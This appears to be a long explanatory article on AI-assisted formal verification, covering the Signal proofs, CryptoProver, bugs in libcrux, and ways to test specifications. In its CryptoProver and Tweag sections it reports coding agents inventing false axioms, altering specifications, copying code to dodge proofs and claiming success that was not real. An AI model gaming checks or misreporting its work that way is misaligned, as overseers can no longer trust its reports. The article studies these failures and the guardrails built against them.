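The proof is a reduction. If an attacker forged tags more often than the bound allows, anyone could tell F from a random function by running the attacker and checking whether it succeeded. Their advantage would be greater than ε, which is impossible by definition. With 128-bit tags and 2⁴⁰ attempts, the term q/2ⁿ is only 2⁻⁸⁸. But cryptographers have not proved that ε is small for the functions in common use. They assume it because years of attacks have failed, and such assumptions sometimes turn out to be false.

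Symbolic proofs are easier to automate, but they can miss attacks that change individual bits. If a message is encrypted with ChaCha20 without authentication, an attacker who correctly guesses that the ciphertext contains m can turn it into a ciphertext of m′ by flipping the bits where m and m′ differ, without knowing the key. A symbolic model misses this attack if it treats the ciphertext as a single unit that can't be altered.

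A security proof for a protocol applies to a particular program only if someone also proves that the program follows the protocol. If both proofs use the same formal description of the protocol, they can be combined to show that the program has the security properties proved for the protocol.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind announced a combined proof of this kind for Signal on 10 November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proved security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, at the level of machine code. Variants of the protocol also protect messages in WhatsApp and Google Messages.

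The proofs cover the two main parts of a one-to-one conversation. PQXDH is the handshake that gives two people their first shared key. Bob may be offline when Alice first writes, so his phone leaves public keys on Signal's server in advance. Alice's phone combines its own keys with Bob's in several Diffie–Hellman exchanges. It then adds a secret protected by a post-quantum key, which even a quantum computer should not be able to break, and hashes it with the results of those exchanges into a single key. An eavesdropper would have to break both kinds of cryptography to recover that key.

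After the handshake, the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. A one-way function computes the next message key, and the phone deletes the old one. Someone who copies the phone's keys cannot reverse the function to read earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy. The phones also keep mixing in fresh secrets, so someone who copied the keys once can no longer read new messages after the next exchanges. This is called post-compromise security. These secrets come from both Diffie–Hellman and a post-quantum scheme called SPQR.

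Chaudhuri and colleagues proved forward secrecy, post-compromise security, authentication and the secrecy of the handshake. The work had three stages:

1. *Specifications.* An agent guided by people turned the security goals into Lean statements. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google*, a Russian news report, writes that Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both helped to draft them and that five specialists directed the agents. According to the announcement, as quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, human experts reviewed every specification.
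2. *Machine code.* The team wrote a formal semantics of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors. It compiled `libsignal` version 0.105.4 and the SPQR library with the standard Rust compiler, and the theorems are about the resulting program for ARM Linux.
3. *Proofs.* A team of Gemini agents searched for proofs without human guidance. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

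Approving the statements first keeps the agents from weakening them, and the choice of machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base.

Antipov puts the program at about 140,000 instructions, or 560 KB. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean for it, roughly 46 per instruction. The theorems depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the semantics. That is one line in 250, but still a lot to study. The agents also audited the finished work and picked out about 1% of the code for experts to recheck. This saves a great deal of reading, but if the agents overlook a misleading definition, the experts may not recheck it.

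DeepMind has published two different figures for the size of the proof. Its web announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines" in the short description but over six million in the body, in the passage that Schneier quotes. The higher figure fits the technical report. The lower one is most likely left over from an earlier draft, although it may count only part of the work. The discrepancy doesn't affect the guarantee.

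The theorems vary in strength. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs for PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet cover only classical attackers, those without a quantum computer, and rest on stated assumptions about the ciphers and other building blocks. Signal added post-quantum cryptography to defend against a future quantum attacker, but the proof for that case is symbolic, a weaker kind of proof, and covers only the secrecy of the handshake.

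Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs that link protocol-level security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The approach is older, since Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying security properties directly on the machine code of protocol implementations for ARM and RISC-V processors. The new work differs in the size and importance of the program and in taking only four weeks.

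### Two old bugs and 15 gaps

DeepMind's agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined. To check that the theorems could fail, the team reintroduced two bugs into test builds that Signal had fixed long ago. Antipov describes one as leaving an unsafe session state in storage and the other as breaking the check of a public key when two people reconnected. For each build, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that it violated a symbolic security theorem.

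The experiment is good evidence that those theorems are not vacuous, since a theorem true of any program would also have held for the faulty builds. It is weaker evidence that the theorems would rule out unknown bugs, because the team chose two bugs whose effects it already understood. The experiment did not test the computational theorems.

Writing the proofs also exposed 15 gaps and mistakes in an earlier scientific analysis of the Double Ratchet, the design that the Triple Ratchet extends. None was a bug in Signal's code, but a developer could have relied on that analysis to build a device that cannot be patched.

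### What the Signal proof leaves out

DeepMind's team verified a small command-line tool it built around `libsignal`. The Android and iOS apps people use to chat contain other builds of the library. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the researchers expect the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Even then, the proof would not cover a compiler bug that affects only the iPhone build. This matters less for device manufacturers, who can verify the exact binary they install.

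The proof also leaves out several things that users rely on:

- *Key generation.* The proof assumes that the program starts with good random keys. A faulty change to the OpenSSL library in the Debian operating system once made keys guessable, and no protocol can protect messages under a key that an attacker can guess.
- *Identity keys.* As the Verifpal result shows, the protocol cannot help two people who hold the wrong keys for each other. Signal introduced an automatic key check in August 2026, but the proof does not cover it.
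- *Side channels.* An attacker may learn secrets from the program's timing or power use.
- *Groups and several devices.* The theorems concern two people with one device each. Antipov mentions a known attack that links a stranger's device to a victim's account, which gives access to the chats without breaking any cryptography.

The proof did not cover WhatsApp's software, although a headline on the news site 9to5Mac extended the result to WhatsApp. Antipov cites independent research from 2026 that found differences between `libsignal` and the protocol code in WhatsApp's web version.

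DeepMind has not disclosed the project's cost. Google told Wired that the method needs a lot of computing power, and Chaudhuri said there is "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

### Signal Shot and translated Rust

A second project, Signal Shot, has the same target but works from the source code. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes it as a program, funded by the Beneficial AI Foundation, to produce a machine-checked proof of the Signal messaging stack in Lean. Lean's developers presented it in June 2026 as a "public moonshot". In its slides, the foundation starts with abstract models of the protocol and the attacker, and with security properties for PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR. The plan is to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean with Aeneas.

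A proof about the source code applies to every phone whose app uses that code, whereas DeepMind's proof applies to one build. However, anyone relying on the source-code proof must trust both the translation and each compiler.

Runtime Verification, which plans to join Signal Shot, has already tried this approach on other cryptographic code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied it to eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two systems for zero-knowledge proofs. They translated the Rust into Lean with Aeneas or a similar tool called Hax. They stated what each function should compute, using existing Lean libraries of cryptographic definitions where they could, and gave some of the proofs to two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph.

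The main example comes from FRI, a test that many zero-knowledge systems use to check that a long table of numbers comes from a low-degree polynomial. FRI works in rounds, and each round folds the table into a shorter one. A short function in Plonky3 decides how much a round shrinks the table, returning k for a factor of 2ᵏ. Suppose the table has 2²⁰ entries, the last round should end at 2⁴, and one round may shrink the table by a factor of at most 2³. The function returns 3, the smaller of 20 − 4 = 16 and 3. If another table with 2¹⁸ entries is due to join, folding must not go past that size, so the function returns 2.

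In February 2026, Aleph proved two theorems about this function. One states that the result never exceeds the limit for a single round, and the other that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. Both proofs are short, and Lean's kernel accepted them. The theorems are useful but fall well short of a full specification. A faulty function that ignored the waiting table and returned 3 instead of 2 would satisfy both, as would one that always returned 0, in which case the table would never shrink. The distance theorem, as printed, also covers only rounds in which no table is waiting.

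The AI provers reliably handled code branches and simple arithmetic. People still had to write the specifications, find the loop invariants, prove the harder polynomial identities, and choose which assumptions to make about outside code. Klaus and colleagues base these findings on two finished proofs and some informal trials. By August 2026, a newer model was writing many of the intermediate specifications.

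### How CryptoProver reported false successes

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents the CryptoProver system. CryptoProver's main test was `curve25519-dalek`, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that Signal uses. Three people had earlier spent five months verifying the library with Verus.

In an early campaign, Sun and colleagues deleted every proof from the verified library but kept the code, specifications and accepted axioms, which created 1,178 gaps. An agent based on Claude Code worked on them for 52 hours in 24 runs, at a cost of $1,452, and reported closing 97.1% of the library's proof obligations.

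The researchers then audited the whole library by hand. Eleven of the proofs depended on axioms that the agent had invented, and ten of the eleven axioms were false. The false axioms made claims about a function's output without requiring that the output came from the function. Such an axiom might state that c = a + b for all a, b and c. Another five proofs passed on their own but broke proofs in other modules. Verus had reported success on each file the agent was working on, and the agent took that as evidence that it had finished.

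In a fresh session, the same model found correct versions of all eleven statements and proved them for $45, so the difficulty of the work does not explain why the agent cheated. Every invented axiom that the researchers could trace came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record. The instructions forbade new axioms, damage to other modules and changes to the specifications. A program enforced only the last rule, which was also the only one the agent never broke in 451 rounds.

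Sun and colleagues concluded that a rule in a prompt is only a suggestion. The final system has eight automatic checks, which they call gates. They reject a round of work if the agent

- has not removed any gap,
- has added an axiom,
- has altered the specification it is meant to prove,
- has broken another file,
- has edited the checking tools,
- has read source code from the version history, where the deleted proofs are still stored,
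- has touched a file marked as frozen, or
- has used any other construct that makes Verus accept code without a proof.

The system ignores the agent's own reports of success and resets long sessions. It accepts the agent's claim that a specification is false only if Verus confirms a counterexample.

The main run was harder than the campaign because the model, Claude Fable 5, also had to write the internal specifications, the statements about helper functions that connect the public interface to basic arithmetic. Weakening these specifications, a risk described in earlier sections, would not have helped the model here, because the public specifications were fixed and the internal ones had to be strong enough to support them. Suppose that the public function `compress` must return the correct encoding of a point and relies on a helper. If the model weakens the helper's specification, Verus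 can assume less about the helper, and the proof of `compress` fails.

CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours for $466.99, and a fresh installation of Verus confirmed 2,031 checks with no errors. The original work took three people five months, but CryptoProver had the advantage of receiving the public specifications and a library of trusted mathematical facts that the original team had to work out. The original proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. The other test avoids this problem because it used the RustCrypto project's ChaCha20 code, which nobody had verified before. CryptoProver verified that code against a specification that people wrote from the internet standard. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors.

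Both are proofs of functional correctness, not of security.

### Security software that an agent wrote from nothing

CryptoProver could not change the code it verified. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had a coding agent write the code as well, in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for verification. Under supervision, the agent produced 77,700 lines, including cryptographic algorithms, the TLS 1.3 protocol that secures web traffic, a parser for the certificates that identify websites, and a client for the Matrix chat network. GNATprove, the automated verifier for SPARK, proved 49,280 conditions about this code. Supervising the agent took between a twentieth and a fortieth of the effort of verifying the code by hand.

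The proofs nevertheless missed several critical defects. This can happen even when a large number of conditions are proved, because many of them typically concern faults such as reading past the end of an array, and the rest depend on what the author specified. For example, a TLS client that never checked a certificate's expiry date could satisfy every condition about memory and arithmetic.

### Bugs in a verified library

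Cryspen describes its Rust library `libcrux` as formally verified. The library includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new standards for post-quantum key exchange and signatures. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that its ML-DSA code produced different keys from the same seed on different computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) traces this to a faulty substitute for a processor instruction and reports four new bugs in Cryspen's libraries. It also criticises Cryspen for not publicly announcing the earlier fault.

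Cryspen replied on 12 February with a post on the strengths and limits of formal verification. As quoted by Symbolic Software, Cryspen wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invited people to look for some. It attributed one known bug to the substitute instruction and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code. Symbolic Software responded the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which reports three more bugs. "CE Labs" is Cryspen, and another copy of Symbolic Software's post uses its real name.

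A crash in a related protocol brings the number of reported bugs to nine. The table shows which premise of the safety argument each bug breaks.

| Reported bug | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| On some ARM chips, a faulty substitute for a missing instruction corrupts hashes, keys and signatures | The model matches the code that runs |
| The encryption library `hpke-rs` accepts a shared secret of all zeros, which an attacker can force | The model matches the code that runs, because the proofs leave this library out |
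| A 32-bit message counter in `hpke-rs` returns to zero and reuses nonces | The same |
| One malformed ciphertext crashes the program | The same |
| A wrapper removes 5 of the 256 random bits in an Ed25519 signing key | The same, because the proofs leave the wrapper out |
| Anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one | The specification rules out bad outcomes |
| The ML-KEM specification rounds wrongly when it decompresses numbers | The specification rules out bad outcomes |
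| The ML-KEM specification leaves out a step of encryption | The specification rules out bad outcomes |
| A lemma states that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit | The checker accepts only valid proofs, because no checker ran |

The bugs differ widely in severity. The lost bits in the signing key leave 2²⁵¹ possibilities, still far too many to search. The counter returns to zero only after about 4.3 billion messages in one session, but nonces then repeat. With ChaCha20, two messages encrypted under the same nonce share the stream s, so XORing the ciphertexts gives m₁ ⊕ m₂, from which an attacker can often recover both messages.

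The ECDSA problem would remain even with a perfect proof of functional correctness. Under the ECDSA standard, if (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, n − s), where n is a fixed constant of the curve. Bitcoin's rules allow only the smaller of s and n − s. A smart contract that prevented repeated payments by keeping a list of used signatures could pay twice, because the altered signature would not be on the list.

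The rounding error in the ML-KEM specification is easy to check by hand. To save space, ML-KEM stores numbers from 0 to 3,328 in only d bits. To restore a stored number y, the standard computes 3329 × y ÷ 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. With whole-number division, this is

floor((3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) ÷ 2ᵈ),

because adding half the divisor before rounding down gives the nearest number. The specification adds 1,664 for every d. That constant is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, but not here. For d = 10 and y = 1, the correct result is floor(3841 ÷ 1024) = 3, whereas the specification gives floor(4993 ÷ 1024) = 4. Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. They do for 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

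The missing step is a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. The polynomial 2 + 3x has the coefficients (2, 3), and its values at x = 1 and x = −1 are (5, −1). ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a form similar to the list of values because that is much faster, and it has to convert the product back to coefficients before adding anything in coefficient form. The specification skips this conversion in one place. The mistake is like adding the coefficients of 1 + x, (1, 1), to the values (5, −1). The result, (6, 0), is neither the coefficients of the sum, (3, 4), nor its values, (7, −1).

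In both cases `libcrux`'s Rust code is right and the specification is wrong. Verification would normally have failed and exposed the mismatch, but according to Symbolic Software, the build settings made the verifier accept, unchecked, the module that links the code to the specification. The verifier also accepted the false lemma about 12-bit numbers without checking it. The default settings skip modules that are slow to check, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that turned the full check on. A status file still listed the lemma's module as completely verified.

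Cryspen can fairly argue that these three mistakes harmed nobody, since the compiled program computes the right values. But Symbolic Software is right that the label was misleading, because users who relied on the status file believed a machine had checked proofs that it had not. The faulty specification would also be dangerous if used to generate new code, because a language model would have to get the rounding wrong to satisfy it, and the verifier would then accept the result.

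The two companies also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes, saying they were not made in good faith, and then adopted the same fixes four days later. On 17 February, Symbolic Software reported more bugs, this time in the ML-DSA code.

Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* reports that Nadim Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, contrasts Cryspen's practice with that of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS's verified cryptography has the same kinds of gaps, but AWS states that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries, keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified, and rechecks the proofs automatically whenever the code changes. A full automatic recheck would have rejected the false lemma the day it was added.

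## How to test a specification before deployment

Developers can find the rounding mistake in Cryspen's ML-KEM specification by evaluating the formula on a few inputs and comparing the results with the standard. They can run several such tests before deployment, and most take little effort. Tests can expose errors in a specification but cannot establish that it is right. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle that, because only the user knows what they intended.

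The assumption `msg.sender ≠ to` from the self-transfer example is a good trial case for the tests below. It leads a verifier to accept a function that creates tokens whenever people send tokens to themselves, and some of the tests don't detect this flaw.

### Vacuity checks

A vacuity check tests whether anything can meet a specification's assumptions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea to 2001, when Beer and colleagues showed that a property can pass a model checker, a tool that explores the states of a system's description, merely because the property's condition never occurs. Commercial model checkers now routinely test for this problem.

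The simplest check tries to prove that the assumptions contradict each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one for Lean that catches, for example, a theorem assuming both x < 0 and x > 0. Because such checks rely on simple tactics, they can miss subtler contradictions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) therefore adds a test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and reruns the original proof. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. The researchers added this test after a mistake in a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Two of the Lean statement's assumptions could not both be true, although its translation back into ordinary language had looked faithful.

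A specification can also be empty because it has no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,640 Dafny solutions to short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that loops end and operations are legal. The prompt, which the team copied from an earlier study, had not asked for postconditions. A script can check whether a program has any postconditions in milliseconds.

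Vacuity checks are reliable within narrow limits. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) planted errors in Lean models of games and in theorems about them. Its audit flagged all six vacuous theorems, but its checks missed every error in the games' rules, as well as the theorems about the wrong goal. The self-transfer assumption also passes a vacuity check, because every ordinary transfer satisfies it.

A developer can test a specification's assumptions by removing each one in turn and running the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the developer can delete the assumption and get a stronger theorem. If it fails, the verifier may return a case that the assumption was hiding, such as a user who sends tokens to their own address. The developer then has to show that the code rejects this case, or fix the code. *ProofPulse* (Silva, 2026) automates part of this for Dafny by tracking which parts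 of a specification the proof used. On 252 programs, its most precise setting raised no false alarms about unnecessary preconditions.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether a specification's conclusion is strong enough. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the verifier on all of them. DeepMind's team did this by hand when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the specification's score is

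rejected mutants ÷ (all mutants − mutants that don't compile − mutants on which the verifier times out).

The table shows which of three versions of the specification catch each of six mutants of the correct `transfer` function from the first section. The first version requires only that the total supply stay the same. The second adds the requirement that a transfer between different addresses change the two balances by the right amounts and leave all others unchanged. The third adds the requirement that the call succeed whenever the caller has enough tokens.

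| Fault in `transfer` | Total supply | With balances | With required success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the amount to the sender's balance instead of subtracting it | caught | caught | caught |
| Never credits the recipient | caught | caught | caught |
| Subtracts the amount from the recipient's balance | caught | caught | caught |
| Credits the sender instead of the recipient | missed | caught | caught |
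| Checks for more than the amount, not at least the amount | missed | missed | caught |
| Omits the `require` line | missed | missed | missed |
| Score | 3/6 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% | 5/6 = 83% |

Every miss except the last points to something the specification left out. In the last, the function behaves the same without its `require` line because Solidity, since version 0.8, has aborted any ordinary subtraction that would go below zero. No correct specification can reject such an equivalent mutant, so the highest possible score here is 83%.

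Most of the work in mutation testing is reviewing equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, whose specifications had an average mutation score of 82%. One person spent eight hours reviewing 284 surviving mutants from 24 files. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 50 were unclear, and 77 revealed five weak specifications. One of those specifications, for inserting a value into a search tree, did not require the value to be in the tree afterwards. At the study's rates, a 300-line contract would produce about 800 mutants, and reviewing the 200 or so survivors would take about six hours.

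Mutation testing can't find a fault that the code and the specification share, because it measures how completely the specification describes what the program already does. The vault discussed earlier lets an attacker steal part of a newcomer's deposit. A specification could describe every detail of that vault's behavior, score highly and still allow the theft.

### Known cases and expected consequences

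Testing a specification on known cases doesn't require a program. In a method Lahiri describes, each test pairs an input with its correct output, and the specification should accept the pair but reject it when the output is altered. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbade repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But for the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts an empty result because it doesn't require the common elements to appear. Amaral and colleagues found the same flaw by deleting the code that adds elements to the result.

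The method depends on its supply of cases. *P³* (2026) runs an existing program on its own tests and checks in Lean that the specification accepts each result. Such tests supply good cases but no bad ones, and Agarwal and colleagues found that many faults show up only on bad cases. They also found that adding cases helped less as the set grew.

Developers can use past thefts from smart contracts as bad cases. They can replay the vault attack and check whether the specification rules out any step. A specification that requires only solvency rules out none of them. Including a self-transfer among the good cases would expose the assumption `msg.sender ≠ to`, because the specification would exclude a legitimate input.

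Developers can also try to prove expected facts from the specification alone. For example, a developer might try to derive from the total-supply property that only the caller can lose tokens. A solver would return a counterexample, such as a call in which Alice takes Bob's 10 tokens. This test finds only the gaps that developers think to check for. Developers also need to run the vacuity check, because any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

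### Two specifications proved equivalent

If two authors write specifications from the same description without seeing each other's work, they are less likely to make the same mistake. A checker can then decide whether the specifications are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one is wrong or the description is ambiguous.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems, each with a Lean specification written by a person. They had agents using three different models write their own specifications and try to prove them equivalent to the human ones, and found faults in 80 of the human specifications. CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. The most common fault in meaning was a misreading of the problem description, which occurred in 21 problems. The most common mistake in writing the Lean, which occurred in 15, was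 using "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, "every position i is in the list and holds a positive number" is false for every list, because some positions lie beyond its end.

Proving code correct against the specifications would have exposed only about half of the faulty ones. In most other cases, the agents wrote a program and a valid proof that it met the wrong specification, and this happened more often when the specification was too weak. Human review and proof attempts also catch different errors. In *AuXSpec* (2026), the two methods together found errors in 14 specifications from a set of 300 problems. Reviewers alone found nine, after a prover had proved a theorem about each faulty statement. Proof attempts alone found two that had passed review, and both methods found the other three.

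An equivalence proof can still mislead. In the few cases where agents proved their specification equivalent to a faulty one, both contained the same bug, both used the same faulty helper definition, or no program could satisfy either. CLEVER's theorem states that a program f meets specification P on all inputs exactly when it meets specification Q on all inputs:

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)).

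Two specifications P and Q can be compared by proving that every program f meets P if and only if it meets Q. If no program meets either specification, both sides are false for every f, so the theorem is true however different P and Q are. Sosso and colleagues recommend requiring agreement on each input separately, or producing a program that meets each specification.

In 13 problems, the two specifications differed because the description allowed both readings. Across the audit, the readings differed most often at the edge of the valid inputs. For a contract, these edge cases include an empty vault, an amount of zero and a transfer to oneself. If one author excludes self-transfers and another does not think to, their specifications will not match.

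### A slow reference program

The specification can be a program, written as simply as possible with no regard for speed. The deployed version then has to return the same result on every input. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) tested this on 189 small Lean programs in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*. Agents produced faster versions of 156, each with a proof that it returns the same results as the original, although half of the 189 gained 12% or less in speed. One program finds the longest increasing sequence within a list of numbers. The original tries taking or skipping each number, which means about a billion combinations for 30 numbers in increasing order. The agent's version stores the best length from each position so that it doesn't have to compute it again.

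If the specification is a reference program, people who can't read a postcondition full of quantifiers may be able to read it, and they can run it. The proof also has to cover every input, so an agent can't add an assumption about the caller.

Smart contracts round, so the theorem often cannot require their results to equal the reference implementation's. For an exchange like Balancer, the reference could compute with exact fractions, and the theorem could require that a trader never pay less than the exact amount. Balancer's second version would fail this test, because a rounding error let traders pay slightly too little.

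The method carries over any mistake in the reference. A reference vault that uses the usual formula for shares loses the victim's deposit in the same way as the deployed one. Ye and colleagues also leave out functions whose effects Lean doesn't define, such as input, output and calls to foreign code. When they applied the method to real applications in C, C++, Go and Rust, agents first had to translate each one into Lean, and only tests checked the translations.

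### Agents prove, people approve

All these tests lose their value if the agent that writes the proof can change the specification afterwards. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov et al., 2026) describes a workflow that prevents this. The workflow targets part of liblzma, a widely used C compression library.

1. People write a model of each function in Rocq and a specification that links the C code to the model.
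2. The team tests the model before proving anything about it. A debugger records the real decoder's memory at the start and end of each call, and the model has to produce the same result from the same start. This led to six corrections, one of them to how the model behaved at the end of the data.
3. Agents write the proofs. They may add auxiliary lemmas but may not change a definition, a theorem statement or a function's specification. An agent that finds a goal unprovable stops and reports one proposed change, with an argument that the change is true of the C code.
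4. A person accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is accepted, agents repair the proofs that it breaks.

In one case, an agent got stuck because an invariant allowed the decoder to be set up for compressed data while its next step was to copy uncompressed data. The agent reported that the C code can never reach this state and suggested a clause to exclude it. The specification's owner checked the argument and approved the clause, and agents then re-proved it at nine places in the code.

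The proof for the main function, 338 lines of C, took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. Shlyakhtun and colleagues lacked the records to measure how many hours people spent on review, so the study shows that the division of labor works but not how much review time it requires. The main function's specification excludes one call that the library permits, with no input and a null pointer. On that call, the code does arithmetic that the C standard leaves undefined. The paper discloses the exclusion, but a user who reads only that the decoder is verified would miss it.

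Reviewers can save effort by approving a rule for generating specifications instead of approving each specification. Theorem Labs used this approach in *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, which translates all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean. A program reads each Rocq statement and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. Language models completed 97% of the translations and their proofs unaided. People spent about 15 hours solving six hard cases, after which the models finished the rest. The 15 hours do not include designing the program, which requires the difficult judgment.

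Theorem Labs describes a flaw in the usual test for equivalence, which requires a mapping in each direction that undoes the other. Any two true statements pass, so "1 = 1" would count as a correct translation of "this compiler is correct". The generator therefore also compares the parts that make up the statements. The grader must stop a model from defining the real numbers as an empty set when the source leaves them abstract. If the model kept the axiom that they are not empty, it could prove anything from the contradiction.

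Generators suit tasks such as translating, optimising or refactoring code, where the new code is correct if it behaves the same as the old code. Tokens that follow one standard could also share a reviewed set of rules, but a mistake in one of those rules would affect every contract checked against it. A contract with a new economic design has no earlier version to match, so somebody has to review its specification individually.

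### Whether short statements make review easy

*Asking the Right Question* argues that review will become manageable because people have to check only a short statement, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, and can leave the proof to Lean. It concedes that they must still understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

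Reviewing a statement takes less work than reviewing its proof. In the Signal project, for example, people had to trust about 26,000 lines instead of 6.5 million. But reviewing a statement is still difficult. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal constraints would keep a simulated player safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve what they read, which made them worse at spotting invalid specifications, and those who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. The constraints used a notation for conditions over time that differs from contract rules, so the exact figure may not carry over. The bias toward approval is more worrying than the figure, because the most dangerous specifications look reasonable.

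Specifications can also be long. For most functions in the liblzma study, the specification is longer than the C code. One 8-line function has a 323-line specification, which has to describe the memory the function touches as well as its result.

Whether a specification is shorter than its code depends on why the code is complicated. If the complexity serves speed, as in sorting or fast multiplication, the specification can leave it out and stay short. If the program consists mostly of rules, such as a lending contract with different interest rates, collateral limits and penalties for each asset, the specification has to repeat them. Even the three-line `transfer` needed clauses about the total, the sender, the recipient, everyone else and when the call must succeed. A long specification is still useful as a second description of the same rules, since a mistake has to appear in both to go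 unnoticed, but it is no easier to read than the code. A short invariant such as solvency is easy to review but leaves most of the program's behavior unspecified.

Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, tried this approach for the software company Tweag, writing almost nothing but specifications for a small solver in Rocq and having a coding agent write the program and the proofs. The solver itself was simple to specify, but the parser and the command-line interface had no obvious specification. The main invariant came to about 50 lines, and Spiwack, whose doctorate involved proofs about programs, left parts out of the first version. As with CryptoProver's internal specifications, the mistake wasted time but did not compromise safety.

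The agent also altered specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms, and once copied the whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. Spiwack found changed statements hard to spot among thousands of lines of new proof, and recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place where any change stands out.

Spiwack concluded that the project would have gone faster by hand without proofs, although the agent was much faster than writing both the program and its proofs by hand. Spiwack was impressed by how well the agent repaired proofs after a change, and acknowledged that a single small project can't settle the question. Development speed also matters less for code that nobody can patch than it did for Tweag. Another objection was that a specification of results does not constrain the algorithm, so the author still has to read the code. *Vero* (2026) reports that agents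 met every specification of one task by trying all possible orderings and picking the best one. Ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, so a contract written this way could satisfy its theorem and still run out of gas on every real call.

### What a second model adds

Since careful human review is scarce, many teams will ask another language model to look for mistakes. Its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. For n judges whose errors have correlation ρ, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

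n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges can never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the strongest available pair may be far from independent.

The same arithmetic applies to two models that each write a specification. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong in 0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 2.9%, of cases. Trying to prove the two specifications equivalent still catches the cases where they are wrong in different ways, which a vote between judges may not. It also avoids the inconsistency of a model acting as judge. Zhang and colleagues looked at ten pairs of Lean statements where GPT-5.2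 had accepted one and rejected the other, and Lean proved nine of the pairs equivalent.

A second model is most useful if it works from different material or does a different job. If it sees the original description but not the first model's specification or code, it is less likely to repeat the first model's interpretation. Alternatively, it can be given the specification and asked for a concrete input and a bad result that the specification allows. This is better than asking for a verdict because anyone can run the example. The attacker in LeVer improved that system's contracts in a similar way.

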